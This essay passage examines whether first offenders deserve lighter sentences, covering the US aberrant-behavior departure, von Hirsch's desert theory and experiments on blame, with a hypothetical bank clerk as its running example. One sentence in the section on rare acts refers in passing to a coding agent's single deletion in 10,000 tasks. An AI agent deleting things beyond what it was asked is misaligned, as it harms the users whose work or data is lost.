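The judge then had to check a list of exclusions. A defendant could not receive the departure if the crime involved death or serious bodily injury or was a serious drug trafficking offence, or if the defendant had fired a gun or used a dangerous weapon. A defendant with more than one criminal history point or any earlier felony conviction, even one too old to earn points, was also ineligible. The Commission thought that some crimes were too serious for this leniency, however unusual they were for the person who committed them, so the Tenth Circuit's manslaughter case would no longer have qualified.

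Even then, judges could grant the departure only in an "extraordinary case". To decide whether a case qualified, they could also consider the defendant's mental and emotional condition, employment record, good works, motive, and efforts to limit the damage.

In *Takai*, the defendant's generosity helped the bribe count as an aberration. Under the new guideline, all four conditions had to be met before generosity could count, so it could not make up for significant planning. Grandmaison's hundred letters would have helped him little, because he had lobbied in secret for months.

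In *United States v. Booe* (2003), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee applied the test. Amielia Booe was a single mother with a one-year-old son, pregnant again, severely depressed and short of money. One morning in August 2002, she left her son with his grandmother, went home instead of to work, and decided to rob a bank. That afternoon she handed over a threatening note, walked out with the money and drove away in her own car. The branch manager wrote down her license plate number, and police stopped her half an hour later.

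Prosecutors argued that she had planned the robbery. The judge replied that an intelligent woman who had planned it carefully would have worn a disguise and hidden her car. She committed the robbery only a few hours after deciding to, and she had never been arrested before. The robbery met all four conditions, and none of the exclusions applied.

The judge had more trouble with "extraordinary", because the guideline didn't define it. He cited her depression, work history, supportive family and clean record, and lowered the offence level by nine. He sentenced her to twelve months, half of it in home detention.

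The judge's reasoning about planning is plausible, though a bad planner might leave the same evidence as someone who had not planned. His use of her record is harder to justify. He relied on it both to show a marked deviation from a law-abiding life and to show that the case was extraordinary, which is close to the double counting that had worried the Third Circuit.

### The tightening in 2003 and the deletion in 2025

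Booe was sentenced shortly before Congress restricted the aberrant-behavior departure. The PROTECT Act of April 2003, a law mainly about crimes against children, barred the departure for child crimes and sexual offences. It also directed the Commission to make downward departures of all kinds substantially rarer.

The Commission's own changes took effect that October and appear in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010). A case now had to be "exceptional" to qualify. The drug exclusion covered any trafficking offence with a mandatory minimum of five years or more, even for low-level defendants whom another law exempted from that minimum. The Commission also added a note that fraud schemes would generally fail the test, since they usually involve repeated acts and significant planning.

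Another change required judges to refuse the departure if the defendant had engaged in "any other significant prior criminal behavior", whether or not it had led to a conviction. This resembles the reasoning in *Smith*, the New South Wales case about a series of undetected frauds.

Section 5K2.20 stayed in this form until the Commission deleted it on November 1, 2025. The guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005. Judges can impose a variance, a sentence outside the guideline range that is based on the general sentencing statute instead of a ground listed in the guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) reports that departures steadily declined over two decades as judges relied more on variances. The 2025 amendment removed the separate step in which judges had to consider departures.

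According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025), deleting the provisions was meant to be "outcome neutral". The Commission did not reject the reasoning behind them, and judges may still base a variance on facts that would have supported a departure.

But the old conditions and exclusions no longer control how a judge uses those facts. A judge may consider the good record of someone who planned a crime for weeks, or give little weight to a sudden lapse that would once have met every condition. Judges already had much of this freedom after *Booker*. Section 5K2.20 is still useful as a checklist because it separates questions that the phrase "out of character" combines.

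### The clerk's theft under the test

Suppose the clerk opens a customer's account to correct an address. She sees that nobody has used the account for years, and moves $4,000 to her own. She had not thought of stealing before that moment, and the whole thing takes ten minutes. A week later she confesses and pays the money back.

Now suppose she makes a list of accounts whose owners rarely check them, prepares false withdrawal slips, and takes the same $4,000 in five withdrawals over ten weeks.

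| Condition in section 5K2.20 | Sudden theft | Planned series |
|---|---|---|
| Single occurrence or transaction | Met | Doubtful, though her lawyer could call it one scheme |
| No significant planning | Met | Not met |
| Limited duration | Met: ten minutes | Probably not met: ten weeks |
| Marked deviation from a law-abiding life | Met | Arguable: twenty honest years, then five thefts |

None of the exclusions applies to the sudden theft, so the next question would be whether the clerk's case was exceptional. Her twenty years at the bank, her youth club and the repayment would all help. Her lawyer would compare her to the driver in *Russell*. She might still lose, since even the driver did not get a departure.

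The planned series fails the test whatever her colleagues write about her. The Eleventh Circuit (1997) heard a real case like this, in which an employee had embezzled more than $100,000. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Bush* (1997) reports that the court rejected the departure because the crime was not a single, spontaneous and thoughtless act. The court was applying the stricter test in force before 2000, but the later one would hardly have helped her.

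In an intermediate case, the clerk makes only one withdrawal, but spends a month preparing the false slip. She has stolen once in twenty years, as in the sudden case, and her colleagues would be just as surprised. She would probably still fail the test because she planned the theft, so the test measures more than how unusual the theft was for her.

### Seven meanings of "out of character"

In *The Out of Character Objection to the Character Condition on Moral Responsibility*, the philosophers Hartman and Matheson (2022) distinguish seven things people can mean by saying that someone acted out of character. Some of the examples below are theirs.

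1. The person acted in ignorance or under coercion. Oedipus married his mother without knowing who she was, after leaving home to avoid doing exactly that.
2. The person had never done that kind of thing before. An accountant who has always filed honest accounts falsifies one for the first time.
3. The person does that kind of thing only rarely. A patient father shouts at his children once every few years.
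4. The act came from a weak disposition, or one that fits poorly with the rest of the person's character. Sally is tight-fisted, but one evening a faint generous streak wins and she pays for everyone's dinner.
5. The act came from a disposition the person does not identify with. A man has racist reactions that he sincerely rejects, and one day he acts on them.
6. The act conflicts with a global trait, which is one that shows itself consistently across a very wide range of situations. A woman who drinks moderately at home, at parties and on dates gets drunk one night.
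7. The person acted for a reason that had no connection to their character at all. A mild professor, whose paper a journal has just rejected, harshly reproaches a teaching assistant, and we stipulate that nothing in his character influenced him.

Hartman and Matheson are interested in moral responsibility. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for an act only if one of their character traits motivated it. A common objection is that we often blame people for acting out of character. David Brink, for instance, pointed to Richard Herrin, who deliberately murdered Bonnie Garland. The murder may have been out of character, but there was no evidence that Herrin was seriously impaired, and it would be very odd to excuse him.

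Hartman and Matheson reply that most such examples don't refute the view. Oedipus is not to blame for marrying his mother. In the next five senses, people often are to blame, but the act may still express some part of their character. Only the last sense would give a counterexample, and they doubt that anyone clearly acts that way in real life. For example, an ordinary professor who snaps after a rejection presumably has some tendency to anger that the rejection set off.

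They may be too quick here. If one can always suggest a subtle trait to explain an act afterward, that explanation is hard to test and isn't strong evidence about the particular act. But they claim only that nobody has produced a clear real-life case of an act that doesn't express character, which doesn't require them to prove that every act does.

By sentencing, a court has usually found the defendant responsible and is deciding whether to reduce the punishment. So their argument doesn't settle whether the clerk should get a lighter sentence. But it shows that the clerk's lawyer could prove the theft was out of character in one sense when it was still in character in another.

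### Rare acts and dispositions

The most important difference for sentencing is between what people rarely do and what they are not disposed to do. This difference reflects two views of character. On the summary view, a character trait is just a pattern in a person's past thoughts and actions. On the dispositional view, it is a stable tendency to notice, think, feel and act in certain ways when the circumstances call for it.

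The summary and dispositional views differ on first offences. Hartman and Matheson imagine a woman raised among thieves who has every inclination to steal but has not yet stolen anything. Her first theft is out of character on the summary view, because it breaks the pattern of her past behaviour, but on the dispositional view it is what one would expect.

They disagree about rare acts too, because a disposition shows only in the right circumstances. Consider two clerks who have each stolen once in twenty years. The first had one chance to take money without anyone noticing and took it, while the second had two hundred such chances and took one. Their thefts are equally rare over time, but if both moved to a job with an unguarded safe, I would expect most employers to worry more about the first.

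One theft at one opportunity is weak evidence, though. A person with only a 10 per cent chance of giving in will sometimes give in the first time. We can't tell from the record whether the first clerk would steal at every such opportunity or was unlucky at the only one she had. We have the same doubt about the coding agent's single deletion in 10,000 tasks.

Frequent acts can also be out of character. Suppose the clerk steals every Friday for three months to pay a lender who is threatening her son. We may learn little from these thefts about how she treats other people's money when nobody is threatening her family.

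### Local and mixed traits

Psychologists have found that small, ordinary features of a situation can greatly change how people behave morally. Some philosophers conclude that few people, if any, have global traits such as honesty or courage in the traditional sense. Hartman and Matheson discuss two accounts of what people have instead.

John Doris proposes that people have local traits, which dispose them to act in a certain way in narrowly specified circumstances. Someone might drink moderately in public but not alone or with family. The clerk might be honest with cash that a colleague will count but dishonest with accounts that nobody checks. Her theft would then be in character for someone with that local trait, even though it would be out of character for the honest woman described in her reference letters.

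Christian Miller proposes mixed traits, which are broad but produce both good and bad behavior. A person's mixed trait for helping might lead them to help a stranger in one situation and ignore one in another. This makes it hard to call any act out of character, since a surprising act can reveal another side of the trait. Miller agrees that it is unclear which helpful or unhelpful acts would be inconsistent with a mixed trait for helping.

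Both views explain how a rare act can express a stable disposition. If the clerk's local trait concerns unchecked accounts and she comes across one only every ten years, she may behave perfectly for a decade without her disposition changing.

A judge risks inventing a trait to fit whatever happened. If the judge says the clerk is disposed to steal from dormant accounts on Tuesday afternoons, her theft is in character by definition. Hartman and Matheson's definition helps to rule this out, because it requires a character trait to last, to operate across a broad enough range of similar circumstances, and to reflect well or badly on the person. A judge who attributes a local trait to the clerk should therefore have evidence from more than one occasion.

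### Which meanings the legal test captures

The requirement of a marked deviation from a law-abiding life mostly covers acts that are out of character in the sense of being first-time or infrequent. A judge looks at what the defendant has done before and asks whether the crime breaks the pattern. The exclusions for earlier convictions and criminal behavior also depend on past conduct. This is the summary view of character, and it cannot distinguish the clerk who had one opportunity to offend from the clerk who had two hundred.

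The conditions on planning and duration come closer to the idea of a weak disposition. Someone who forges slips for ten weeks has to keep choosing to steal, and there are many chances for her better tendencies to prevail. A ten-minute theft could result from a weak impulse that happened to prevail once. Planning is an imperfect guide, though, because an impulsive person's sudden theft may be typical of them, and a methodical person may plan even the one crime of their life. The *Carey* court instead cared about spontaneity because it might make the offender less accountable. Andrew von Hirsch's account of the uncharacteristic act is one attempt to explain why a lapse should reduce blame.

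Evidence of good works and steady employment suggests a global trait that the crime contradicts. *Takai* shows that this inference can be uncertain. The trial judge found that the defendants had mainly wanted to help members of their immigrant community, and the appeal court treated Takai's generosity to strangers as evidence that the bribe was an aberration. But that generosity may also have led him to lend a student money for the bribe, so the crime was arguably consistent with his generosity even though it was out of character for a law-abiding man.

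The guidelines handled coercion mainly through a separate departure. Section 5K2.20 did not mention whether defendants identified with the impulse they acted on, though a prompt confession or repayment may be some evidence that they rejected it. It also did not require that the act have no connection to the defendant's character. The driver in *Russell* acted without much thought, but the $80,000 presumably tempted him because of something already in his character.

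The most useful evidence of the clerk's disposition would be how often she had passed up the same opportunity. The bank could check how many dormant accounts she had handled alone and whether money was missing from any of them. Section 5K2.20 did not name this kind of evidence, but a lawyer could have presented it as part of her employment record.

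## Reasons for punishing an uncharacteristic act less

Even if the judge accepts that the clerk's theft was out of character, the customer's money is still gone, and the clerk knew that taking it was wrong. The judge needs a reason to punish her less than another thief who took the same amount in the same way.

If punishment is only a means of preventing crime, first offenders should be punished less because they reoffend less often. People who think a sentence should match desert, meaning what the offender deserves for the crime, cannot shorten it just because the offender seems unlikely to reoffend. The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch accepted that restriction in *Desert and Previous Convictions in Sentencing* (1981) and still argued that first offenders deserve less punishment.

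### The plea that the act was unlike the person

Von Hirsch started from everyday life. People whose friends or colleagues confront them about a misdeed often say that they don't know what got into them, and that it isn't like them to do such a thing. He thought this was a legitimate request for less blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Punishment expresses disapproval, as ordinary reproof does.
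2. The wrongful act justifies the disapproval, but the disapproval falls on the person. We reprove and punish people, not acts.
3. If the act is out of keeping with how the person has behaved before, it is a weaker basis for disapproving of the person.
4. So someone who acts uncharacteristically deserves somewhat less disapproval, and therefore less punishment, than the act would otherwise call for.

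The plea does not make the theft less serious. The clerk can admit that she understood what she was doing and that nobody provoked her. She disputes only that committing a serious wrong justifies fully condemning her.

Judges sometimes separate the two judgments in the same way. In *Ryan v The Queen* (2001), the High Court of Australia case about the priest with an otherwise unblemished reputation, Justice McHugh recalled a 1957 decision about a barrister convicted of manslaughter. Justice Kitto had thought the barrister's crime did not "warrant any conclusion as to the man's general behaviour or inherent qualities". He would not have suspended the barrister from practice even during the prison sentence, though his colleagues disagreed.

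Von Hirsch thought that calling an act uncharacteristic could help us judge what a person deserves, as well as predict what they will do. If a professor is habitually late, students can use that fact to decide when to turn up for class, and a committee can use it to deny him a teaching prize, even if he has retired and will never be late again. Similarly, the clerk's twenty honest years could affect what she deserves even if no bank will ever employ her again.

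The plea that an act was out of character loses force with repetition. Suppose the bank disciplines the clerk for the theft and she steals again. She can't credibly say that she doesn't know what got into her, because she has done it before. She would then deserve full blame for the second theft, but no extra blame for the first, because she has already been blamed for it. Von Hirsch could not say how many repetitions exhaust the plea. But he insisted that once it is exhausted, further offences should not keep raising the punishment, because otherwise a long enough series of petty crimes would eventually bring a severe sentence.

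Some earlier wrongs weaken the plea that an act was out of character more than others. Von Hirsch asked whether the old and new acts violated similar moral principles. A person who cheats doesn't help his case much by pointing out that last time he only stole. He has a better case if his earlier fault was failing to help a friend in need. It also matters how serious the earlier wrong was, since someone who has committed only petty acts of malice can still truthfully say that he has never done anything this bad.

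### Why von Hirsch gave up the argument from notice

Von Hirsch had defended the lighter sentence differently five years earlier, in his book *Doing Justice*. He argued that the law addresses its prohibitions to the general public, and that a first conviction makes the offender vividly aware of the prohibition as an individual. Someone who offends again has ignored a personal censure, and so is more culpable than before.

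By 1981 he thought this was insufficient, because he had not explained why belonging to a large audience should reduce anyone's blame. If he meant that first offenders don't know their conduct is wrong, the argument fails for nearly all ordinary crime. The clerk, for example, already knew that she shouldn't take customers' money.

Under the older argument, he also had to say that a conviction changes how blameworthy the next act itself is, a claim he came to see as strained. The clerk's knowledge, her intention and the customer's loss are the same whether or not she has a prior conviction. In the later version, her record affects only how far the judge should extend condemnation of the theft to her as a person.

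Notice could still matter for someone who breaks an obscure regulation without knowing it exists. But that person's defence is ignorance, and a long clean record adds little to it.

### Tolerance for human frailty

The weak point in the later argument is its third step, because a critic could agree that the theft was unlike the clerk and still ask why anyone should disapprove of her less. Von Hirsch answered that people who usually behave well may lose their self-control in a moment of weakness or wilfulness. When we disapprove of them less, we show some respect for the times they did restrain themselves and some sympathy for a weakness that most of us share.

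Von Hirsch also argued that a wrongdoer deserves a second chance. Blame is partly meant to make people reconsider how they behave. When we blame someone for the first time, we don't yet know how they will respond, and treating them as a moral agent means presuming that they will take the blame seriously until they show otherwise. He thought every first offender was entitled to a second chance, including those who seemed unlikely to use it well, so this presumption isn't a forecast.

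These two considerations usually favor the same people, but not always. If the clerk has secretly stolen thirty times before, she has shown no restraint that anyone could respect, so the appeal to frailty does little for her. But nobody has confronted her, so she has not had the chance to respond to blame. Von Hirsch would have a court ignore the earlier thefts unless she had been convicted of them, since a court should not punish people for unproved crimes. He set aside cases in which an offender is sentenced for a whole series of crimes at once, as in *Smith*.

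Both considerations depend on how tolerant people should be. Von Hirsch remarked that among angels even a first wrong might be shocking enough to justify full disapproval, and he granted that a sufficiently puritanical person could take the same view of humans. He did not take that view himself, and he denied that the idea of desert required it. His case therefore rests on a moral attitude that a stern critic might not share.

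Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch’s Censure Theory*, criticizes von Hirsch's use of common sense about blame. Von Hirsch has cited surveys in which people largely agree about which crimes are more serious. Brooks replies that people may have learned those rankings from the legal system they live under, much as children pick up a political party from their parents. In that case, their agreement would not show how courts ought to punish. People can also agree for different reasons. For example, one person may support life sentences for murder because they are deserved, and another because they deter.

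Brooks is writing about the seriousness of crimes, but a similar worry applies to the plea "it's not like me". We may accept it mainly because we grew up hearing other people accept it. Von Hirsch partly answers this worry by giving reasons for the practice. A survey showing that the practice is popular would add little, whether or not someone finds the point about frailty convincing.

### Whether the record is irrelevant to desert

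George Fletcher, a criminal law theorist, held that the punishment an offender deserves depends on how wrongful the crime was and how far it can properly be attributed to the offender's choice. Neither depends on the clerk's previous twenty years. Von Hirsch objected that this excludes the offender's record by definition, without showing that it ought to be excluded.

Fletcher also suggested why repetition strikes people as worse. A child who keeps breaking a parent's rules is defying the parent, and Fletcher suspected that von Hirsch was treating repeat offenders as rebels in the same way. He argued that officials in a liberal society hold legally defined offices and should not react as though a persistent criminal had challenged their personal authority.

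Von Hirsch agreed that the law should not punish disobedience for its own sake, but denied that his argument required this. A friend has no authority over me but can still reproach me for a selfish act. If I do it again, my friend will be more annoyed because the act was wrong and I can no longer say it was unlike me, not because I disobeyed an order. This seems a good answer to Fletcher, since the plea is most familiar between equals.

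Another critic, Richard Singer, feared that the plea would bring the offender's whole life back into the courtroom, including religion, marriage, childhood and "whether he loves animals". Von Hirsch answered that a court can tell whether an act was characteristic just from whether and how often the person has done such things before, which is a much narrower question than whether the person has a good character.

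Even that narrow question can lead into private life. Von Hirsch imagined a consulting engineer convicted for the first time, for billing a client for nonexistent services. Several employers have dismissed him for lying about his credentials, his professional body has censured him, and his family knows him as a habitual liar. Everyone who knows him would think the fraud was in character. Von Hirsch would still have the court treat him as a first offender, because if the state should not make his private lies a crime, it should not punish him for them indirectly through his sentence for fraud.

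So von Hirsch's legal discount is deliberately cruder than the everyday plea. He also thinks past conduct that was not criminal should neither increase nor reduce a defendant's punishment, so the clerk's youth club and letters of reference would not count.

### A discount for first offenders or a premium for repeat offenders

Singer also argued that punishing first offenders less is the same as punishing repeat offenders more. Von Hirsch replied that one can tell them apart only by comparing both with a fixed point, which for him was the sentence in a system that ignored records. Suppose such a system would give every thief like the clerk twelve months. A discount might give first offenders eight months and repeat offenders twelve, while a premium might give them twelve and sixteen. The gap is four months either way, but only the discount keeps every sentence at or below twelve months.

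Nobody knows what the sentence would be in the imaginary system. Von Hirsch suggested drawing up a scale of penalties that left out previous convictions and comparing it with the real one, though he admitted the method was crude.

Other scholars have tried to justify the premium, which has proved difficult for those who think punishment should follow desert. In a 2008 article, Youngjae Lee quoted a remark comparing a plausible desert-based justification to the Loch Ness monster. He then offered his own in *Recidivism as Omission* (2009), which argues that repeat offenders are at fault for an omission, failing to reform after a conviction. His argument does not need to assume that they are bad people or are defying authority, because the conviction changes their relationship with the state. On his account, the state has obligations in that relationship too, so it may share the blame when someone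 reoffends.

*Play Fair with Recidivists* (2012) takes this further and treats recidivism as itself a kind of offence against the criminal law as a cooperative practice. Von Hirsch had already warned that once the state can punish people for breaching a general duty of cooperation or good citizenship, it can give that duty whatever weight it likes, and repeated minor crimes could bring harsh sentences. Guha Krishnamurthi, a law professor, rejects the premium altogether. He argues that any difference in treatment needs a rigorous justification, and that none of the proposed justifications is good enough.

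Lee's account gives little reason to reduce the clerk's sentence. She has no earlier conviction, so she has not failed to reform after one. That is only a reason not to give her more than the ordinary sentence for her theft.

### Deliberate killing and other grave crimes

Hartman and Matheson discuss Brink's example of Richard Herrin, who deliberately murdered Bonnie Garland. This is also a hard case for von Hirsch's plea.

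On von Hirsch's view, the plea reduces blame without removing it, so Herrin would still be guilty and deserve severe punishment. But the example is a problem for that view, because a first-time murderer can nearly always say that he had never killed anyone before. If that alone reduced the sentence, courts would hardly ever impose the full punishment for murder.

The appeal to frailty may have a limit. Von Hirsch extended tolerance to conduct that fallible people may have "understandable temptations" to commit. Most people can imagine being tempted by an unattended account when they are short of money, but it is much harder to see a deliberate killing as an ordinary human slip. Sympathy should therefore shrink as the crime becomes graver and as the offender spends longer planning it.

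The second-chance argument has no such limit, because von Hirsch thought that every first offender should have a second chance. He could say that Herrin deserves slightly less punishment than a man who murders again after a murder conviction. That is less strange than excusing Herrin, but many people would still reject any reduction for a deliberate murder. If they are right, the argument cannot apply to every crime, and something other than the offender's record has to determine which crimes it covers.

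### Whether blame needs a lasting quality in the person

The philosopher David Hume had a more radical view of character. He wrote that actions are "temporary and perishing", and that a person cannot become the object of punishment for an action that came from nothing "durable or constant" in them. Kauppinen (2015), in *Character and Blame in Hume and Beyond*, reconstructs and partly defends the argument, which we can state in three steps:

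1. Blame is an attitude towards a person, but an act is over as soon as the person has done it.
2. The act can attach to the person afterwards only if it came from some lasting quality of theirs.
3. So if an act came from no lasting quality, nobody should blame the person for it.

Hume thought ordinary excuses supported his view. We usually forgive people who cause harm by accident or honest mistake, and he explained this by saying that such harms reveal no defect of character.

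His conclusion is much stronger than von Hirsch's. It implies that the clerk would deserve no blame at all if her theft came from nothing lasting in her. That seems wrong, because people do blame a kind person who says something cruel under pressure. Kauppinen recalls rushing for a train at Penn Station in New York with two small children and swearing when someone pushed a woman in a wheelchair into the elevator ahead of his pram. Readers might blame him somewhat even if he had never done such a thing before.

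A follower of Hume can reply, much as Hartman and Matheson did about the mild professor, that such a person always had the disposition to act that way. The philosopher George Sher thinks this reply applies too widely, because for nearly every person and every kind of wrong, there are probably some conditions in which that person would do it. Kauppinen answers that we blame people only for dispositions they act on, so those who never meet such conditions are lucky.

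That answer defends Hume's theory, but it also removes the theory's reason for punishing the clerk less. If her theft shows that she was disposed to steal from an unwatched account, then it came from something lasting in her character.

Kauppinen's own solution distinguishes two kinds of blame. Reactive blame consists of feelings such as resentment and indignation at the ill will or disregard in a particular act. Through these feelings, the person who blames calls on the wrongdoer to answer for the act. Relational blame means changing the relationship, for example by withdrawing trust. He illustrates the difference with a wife whose husband has had a brief affair. She may stop resenting him once he shows he is sorry, but take years to trust him again, if she ever does.

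He thinks character matters mainly for relational blame. If a good friend makes fun of me once, I may resent it that evening, but I have no reason to end the friendship unless the incident shows me something new about them. Likewise, the clerk's customer might fully resent the theft, while colleagues who thought it an isolated lapse could reasonably keep trusting the clerk.

A criminal sentence looks more like reactive blame, because the court condemns a particular act and holds the offender to account for it. If so, Kauppinen's argument is a better reason for letting the clerk return to ordinary life afterwards than for shortening her sentence. Von Hirsch must also show that our indignation itself should be milder when the act was out of character, and he relies on frailty and the second chance to do so.

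### Credit for good deeds

In *Ryan*, Justice McHugh gave two different grounds for considering good character. The first, that the crime may have been out of character and the offender may be unlikely to repeat it, combines a claim about the act with a prediction.

The second reason is that a morally good person deserves less punishment for the same offence. This gives the offender credit for being good, and McHugh said that courts had articulated it less often. It relies on the offender's life as a whole, so good deeds can help even if they have nothing to do with the crime. The clerk's lawyer would only need to show that the clerk had done a lot of good, not that the theft was surprising.

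McHugh quoted Walker and Padfield, who found it remarkable that men had received shorter prison terms for deeds such as giving a kidney to a sister. They thought that courts in such cases were sentencing people for their moral worth and calculating it by "a sort of moral book-keeping". They considered this method unreliable because spectacular acts counted for more than quiet decency. In a 1982 English case, the appeal court said that the sentencing judge might have thought a man a "more valuable member of society" if the judge had known about the man's act of bravery.

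McHugh did not try to answer this criticism. He said only that good character was an established mitigating factor at common law. The High Court of Australia held that the priest should have received some leniency for his good character.

The majority of the NSW Sentencing Council found the criticism persuasive. They quoted descriptions of the practice as a balance sheet, with the crime on the minus side and creditable social acts on the plus side, and as a bank balance. They also worried that the credit makes the offence look less serious. The clerk's founding of a youth club doesn't reduce the amount her customer lost.

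Justice Callinan made perhaps the best case for credit in his judgment in *Ryan*. He compared two priests who commit the same offences, only one of whom has otherwise served people diligently for many years, and saw no reason why the diligent one should not be treated somewhat differently. Most people would probably agree that the two men have led different lives, but we can praise the diligent priest for his work without concluding that he deserves less punishment for his crimes. Callinan's comparison does not show that good deeds reduce the blame for unrelated wrongs, which the case for credit requires.

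Another defence is that a court that ignores major contributions to society may seem to belittle them, and so weaken the shared values that encourage such work. A judge could avoid this by acknowledging the contributions in open court without changing the sentence.

Credit may also favour people with money and social standing, who have more opportunities to do impressive public works. The Council's two dissenting members replied that people of every class can show good character through honesty, selflessness and caring for a family. They are right, but courts may still give more weight to conspicuous acts, as Walker and Padfield worried.

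The dissenters' stronger argument, which did not depend on credit, was that a crime may be less blameworthy if it was an aberration, committed under exceptional pressure or in a momentary lapse of judgment. This is close to von Hirsch's appeal to frailty. It could help the clerk who saw an unattended account and gave in, even if she had never done any charitable work.

### Experiments on character and blame

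Von Hirsch based his argument on everyday blame, so it matters whether people do blame others less for uncharacteristic acts. The evidence is mixed. *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, by Irving, Murray and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which people had played either fairly or unfairly in an economic game. Participants blamed the unfair players more for an unrelated harm. Because the experiment compared fair players with unfair ones, it does not show whether the fair players earned credit or the unfair players attracted extra blame. In other studies, the effect of character disappeared once participants had suitable information about what the person was thinking.

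Irving and colleagues ran five experiments about people who make mistakes because their mind is elsewhere. In the first, 240 participants read about Randy, who forgets a cake in the oven and burns it on the day of his friend's birthday party. Some read that Randy was conscientious and rarely got distracted, and others that he was forgetful. The researchers also varied whether he could easily have pulled his mind back to the cake that day. Participants rated how much his friend should blame him, from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, 255 participants read a similar story about Ray, who misses his bus stop and leaves a friend waiting.

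| Story | Control over his thoughts that day | Average blame if forgetful | Average blame if conscientious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned cake | High | 5.26 | 4.93 |
| Burned cake | Low | 3.84 | 3.55 |
| Missed bus stop | High | 5.95 | 5.90 |
| Missed bus stop | Low | 4.91 | 5.11 |

Participants blamed the man considerably more when he had control over his thoughts. His character made no statistically significant difference in either story.

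In the next two experiments, with 225 and 233 participants, people were not told how much control he had that day. They judged for themselves whether he could easily have stopped his mind from wandering. Character again made no overall difference to blame, because two effects roughly cancelled out. People assumed that a forgetful man had less control and so blamed him less, by about 0.45 points in the cake story. Apart from that, they blamed him more for being forgetful, by about 0.63 points.

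The fifth experiment tested where the extra blame came from. The 149 participants first judged Randy without knowing his character, then learned that he was forgetful or conscientious and could revise their ratings. Those who learned that he was forgetful tended to think the burned cake revealed more about the kind of person he was "deep down inside", which was associated with more blame. They also tended to think he had less control, which was associated with less blame. The net change in blame was close to zero.

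This partly supports von Hirsch, since people do seem to blame someone less when a lapse reveals little about who they are. But a good record also suggests that the person could have done better, which increases blame. The clerk's lawyer might face the same problem, because the more the letters show that the clerk is careful and self-controlled, the easier it is to think she could have stopped herself.

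There are reasons to be cautious about applying these results to her. The researchers randomly assigned Randy's character, but not participants' beliefs about his control or his deeper self, so the two separate effects are less certain than the overall finding. Forgetting a cake is also negligent, whereas theft is intentional, and Irving and colleagues suggest that the double effect may occur only with negligence. Conscientiousness also differs from traits like honesty or kindness because it is closely tied to self-control.

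Still, the experiments count against the assumption that good character always lowers blame. Von Hirsch's argument is about what people ought to do, so the experiments don't refute it, but they make it riskier for him to treat the everyday plea as a settled practice that the law can simply adopt.

### Lower risk as a sufficient reason

A judge may not have to settle these arguments about desert. Hessick and Berman argue in *Towards a Theory of Mitigation* that a court should reduce a sentence whenever any of the main theories of punishment supports a reduction. They reason that the state has to justify punishing someone but needs no comparable justification for leaving them alone. Governments also punish for several purposes at once, so if one of those purposes gives less support for punishing a particular offender, that offender should get a lighter sentence than the average person who committed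 the same crime.

Under this approach, the clerk's low risk of reoffending would be enough to justify a lighter sentence, even if Fletcher and Singer were right that her record has no bearing on what she deserves. Hessick and Berman reviewed state sentencing laws and guidelines, along with surveys of judges and the public, and found eight widely accepted grounds for mitigation. These include reduced culpability and a low likelihood of reoffending, but not good works unrelated to the crime.

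Someone who believes in equal punishment for equal wrongs will object that two thieves who deserve the same sentence would serve different ones because of a prediction. Hessick and Berman can reply that nobody gets more punishment than the state can justify, but that may not satisfy the thief with the longer sentence, who wants a reason for the difference.

Their rule is also more controversial when blame and risk conflict. They give the example of diminished intellectual capacity, which may make an offender less blameworthy but more likely to offend again. They would reduce the sentence because one theory supports it. Australian courts are more hesitant, and McHugh noted in *Ryan* that the need to protect the public can cancel such a reduction. The clerk's case does not raise that conflict, because her record is a reason to expect less crime from her and, if von Hirsch is right, to blame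 her less.

### The reasons that survive

The argument from notice fails for ordinary crimes, and the argument from credit lacks a reason why good deeds should offset unrelated wrongs. Five reasons remain, and they require different things of the offender:

1. **Respect for past restraint.** The offender must have resisted similar temptations before. A clerk who had never been alone with a customer's account would have little restraint to point to.
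2. **Sympathy for human frailty.** The crime must be a lapse that an ordinary, decent person could understand. The clerk who took a sudden chance qualifies more easily than the one who spent a month preparing a false slip.
3. **A second chance.** Nobody must have formally censured the offender for a similar wrong before, and the offender must be able to understand blame and change in response to it. Good works and a warm reputation are unnecessary.
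4. **Continued trust.** The act must not reveal a lasting trait that gives other people reason to treat the offender differently. This supports restoring the clerk's relationships more clearly than it supports a shorter sentence.
5. **Lower risk.** There must be good evidence that people with the offender's record and circumstances are less likely to reoffend. The offender need not deserve less blame, but the judge must accept that preventing crime is a proper reason for adjusting a sentence.

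## Setting the size of the discount and refusing it

These reasons don't settle how much the judge should take off the clerk's sentence. US federal law sets a fixed reduction for nearly everyone who has no criminal history points and has committed an eligible crime. Judges in Australia and England weigh a good record case by case, and the hardest arguments there have been over whether they may give it no weight.

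### A fixed reduction for people with no points

Since November 2023, section 4C1.1 of the US guidelines has lowered the offence level by two for people with zero criminal history points, as long as the crime had none of certain aggravating features. In *Marcello*, the Third Circuit objected that first offenders already benefit from being in the lowest criminal history category. The reduction is a partial response to that objection, because the category also includes people with one point, who reoffend considerably more often but used to get the same sentencing range as first offenders.

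The value of two levels depends on where the offender starts. For the lowest category, the sentencing table gives these ranges in months:

| Level before | Range before | Level after | Range after | Cut in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0–6 | 6 | 0–6 | None |
| 13 | 12–18 | 11 | 8–14 | 4 months |
| 20 | 33–41 | 18 | 27–33 | 6 months |
| 30 | 97–121 | 28 | 78–97 | 19 months |

The reduction lowers the minimum sentence by roughly a fifth for an offender at level 20 or level 30. At level 8 and below it makes no difference, because the sentencing range already starts at zero. A theft as small as the clerk's $4,000 could start at one of those levels.

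The offender has to meet eleven criteria. Among other things, she must not have used violence or credible threats of violence, caused death or serious injury, possessed a gun in connection with the crime, committed a sex offence, or personally caused substantial financial hardship. Because of the last criterion, the clerk might get no reduction if the account held most of what the customer owned.

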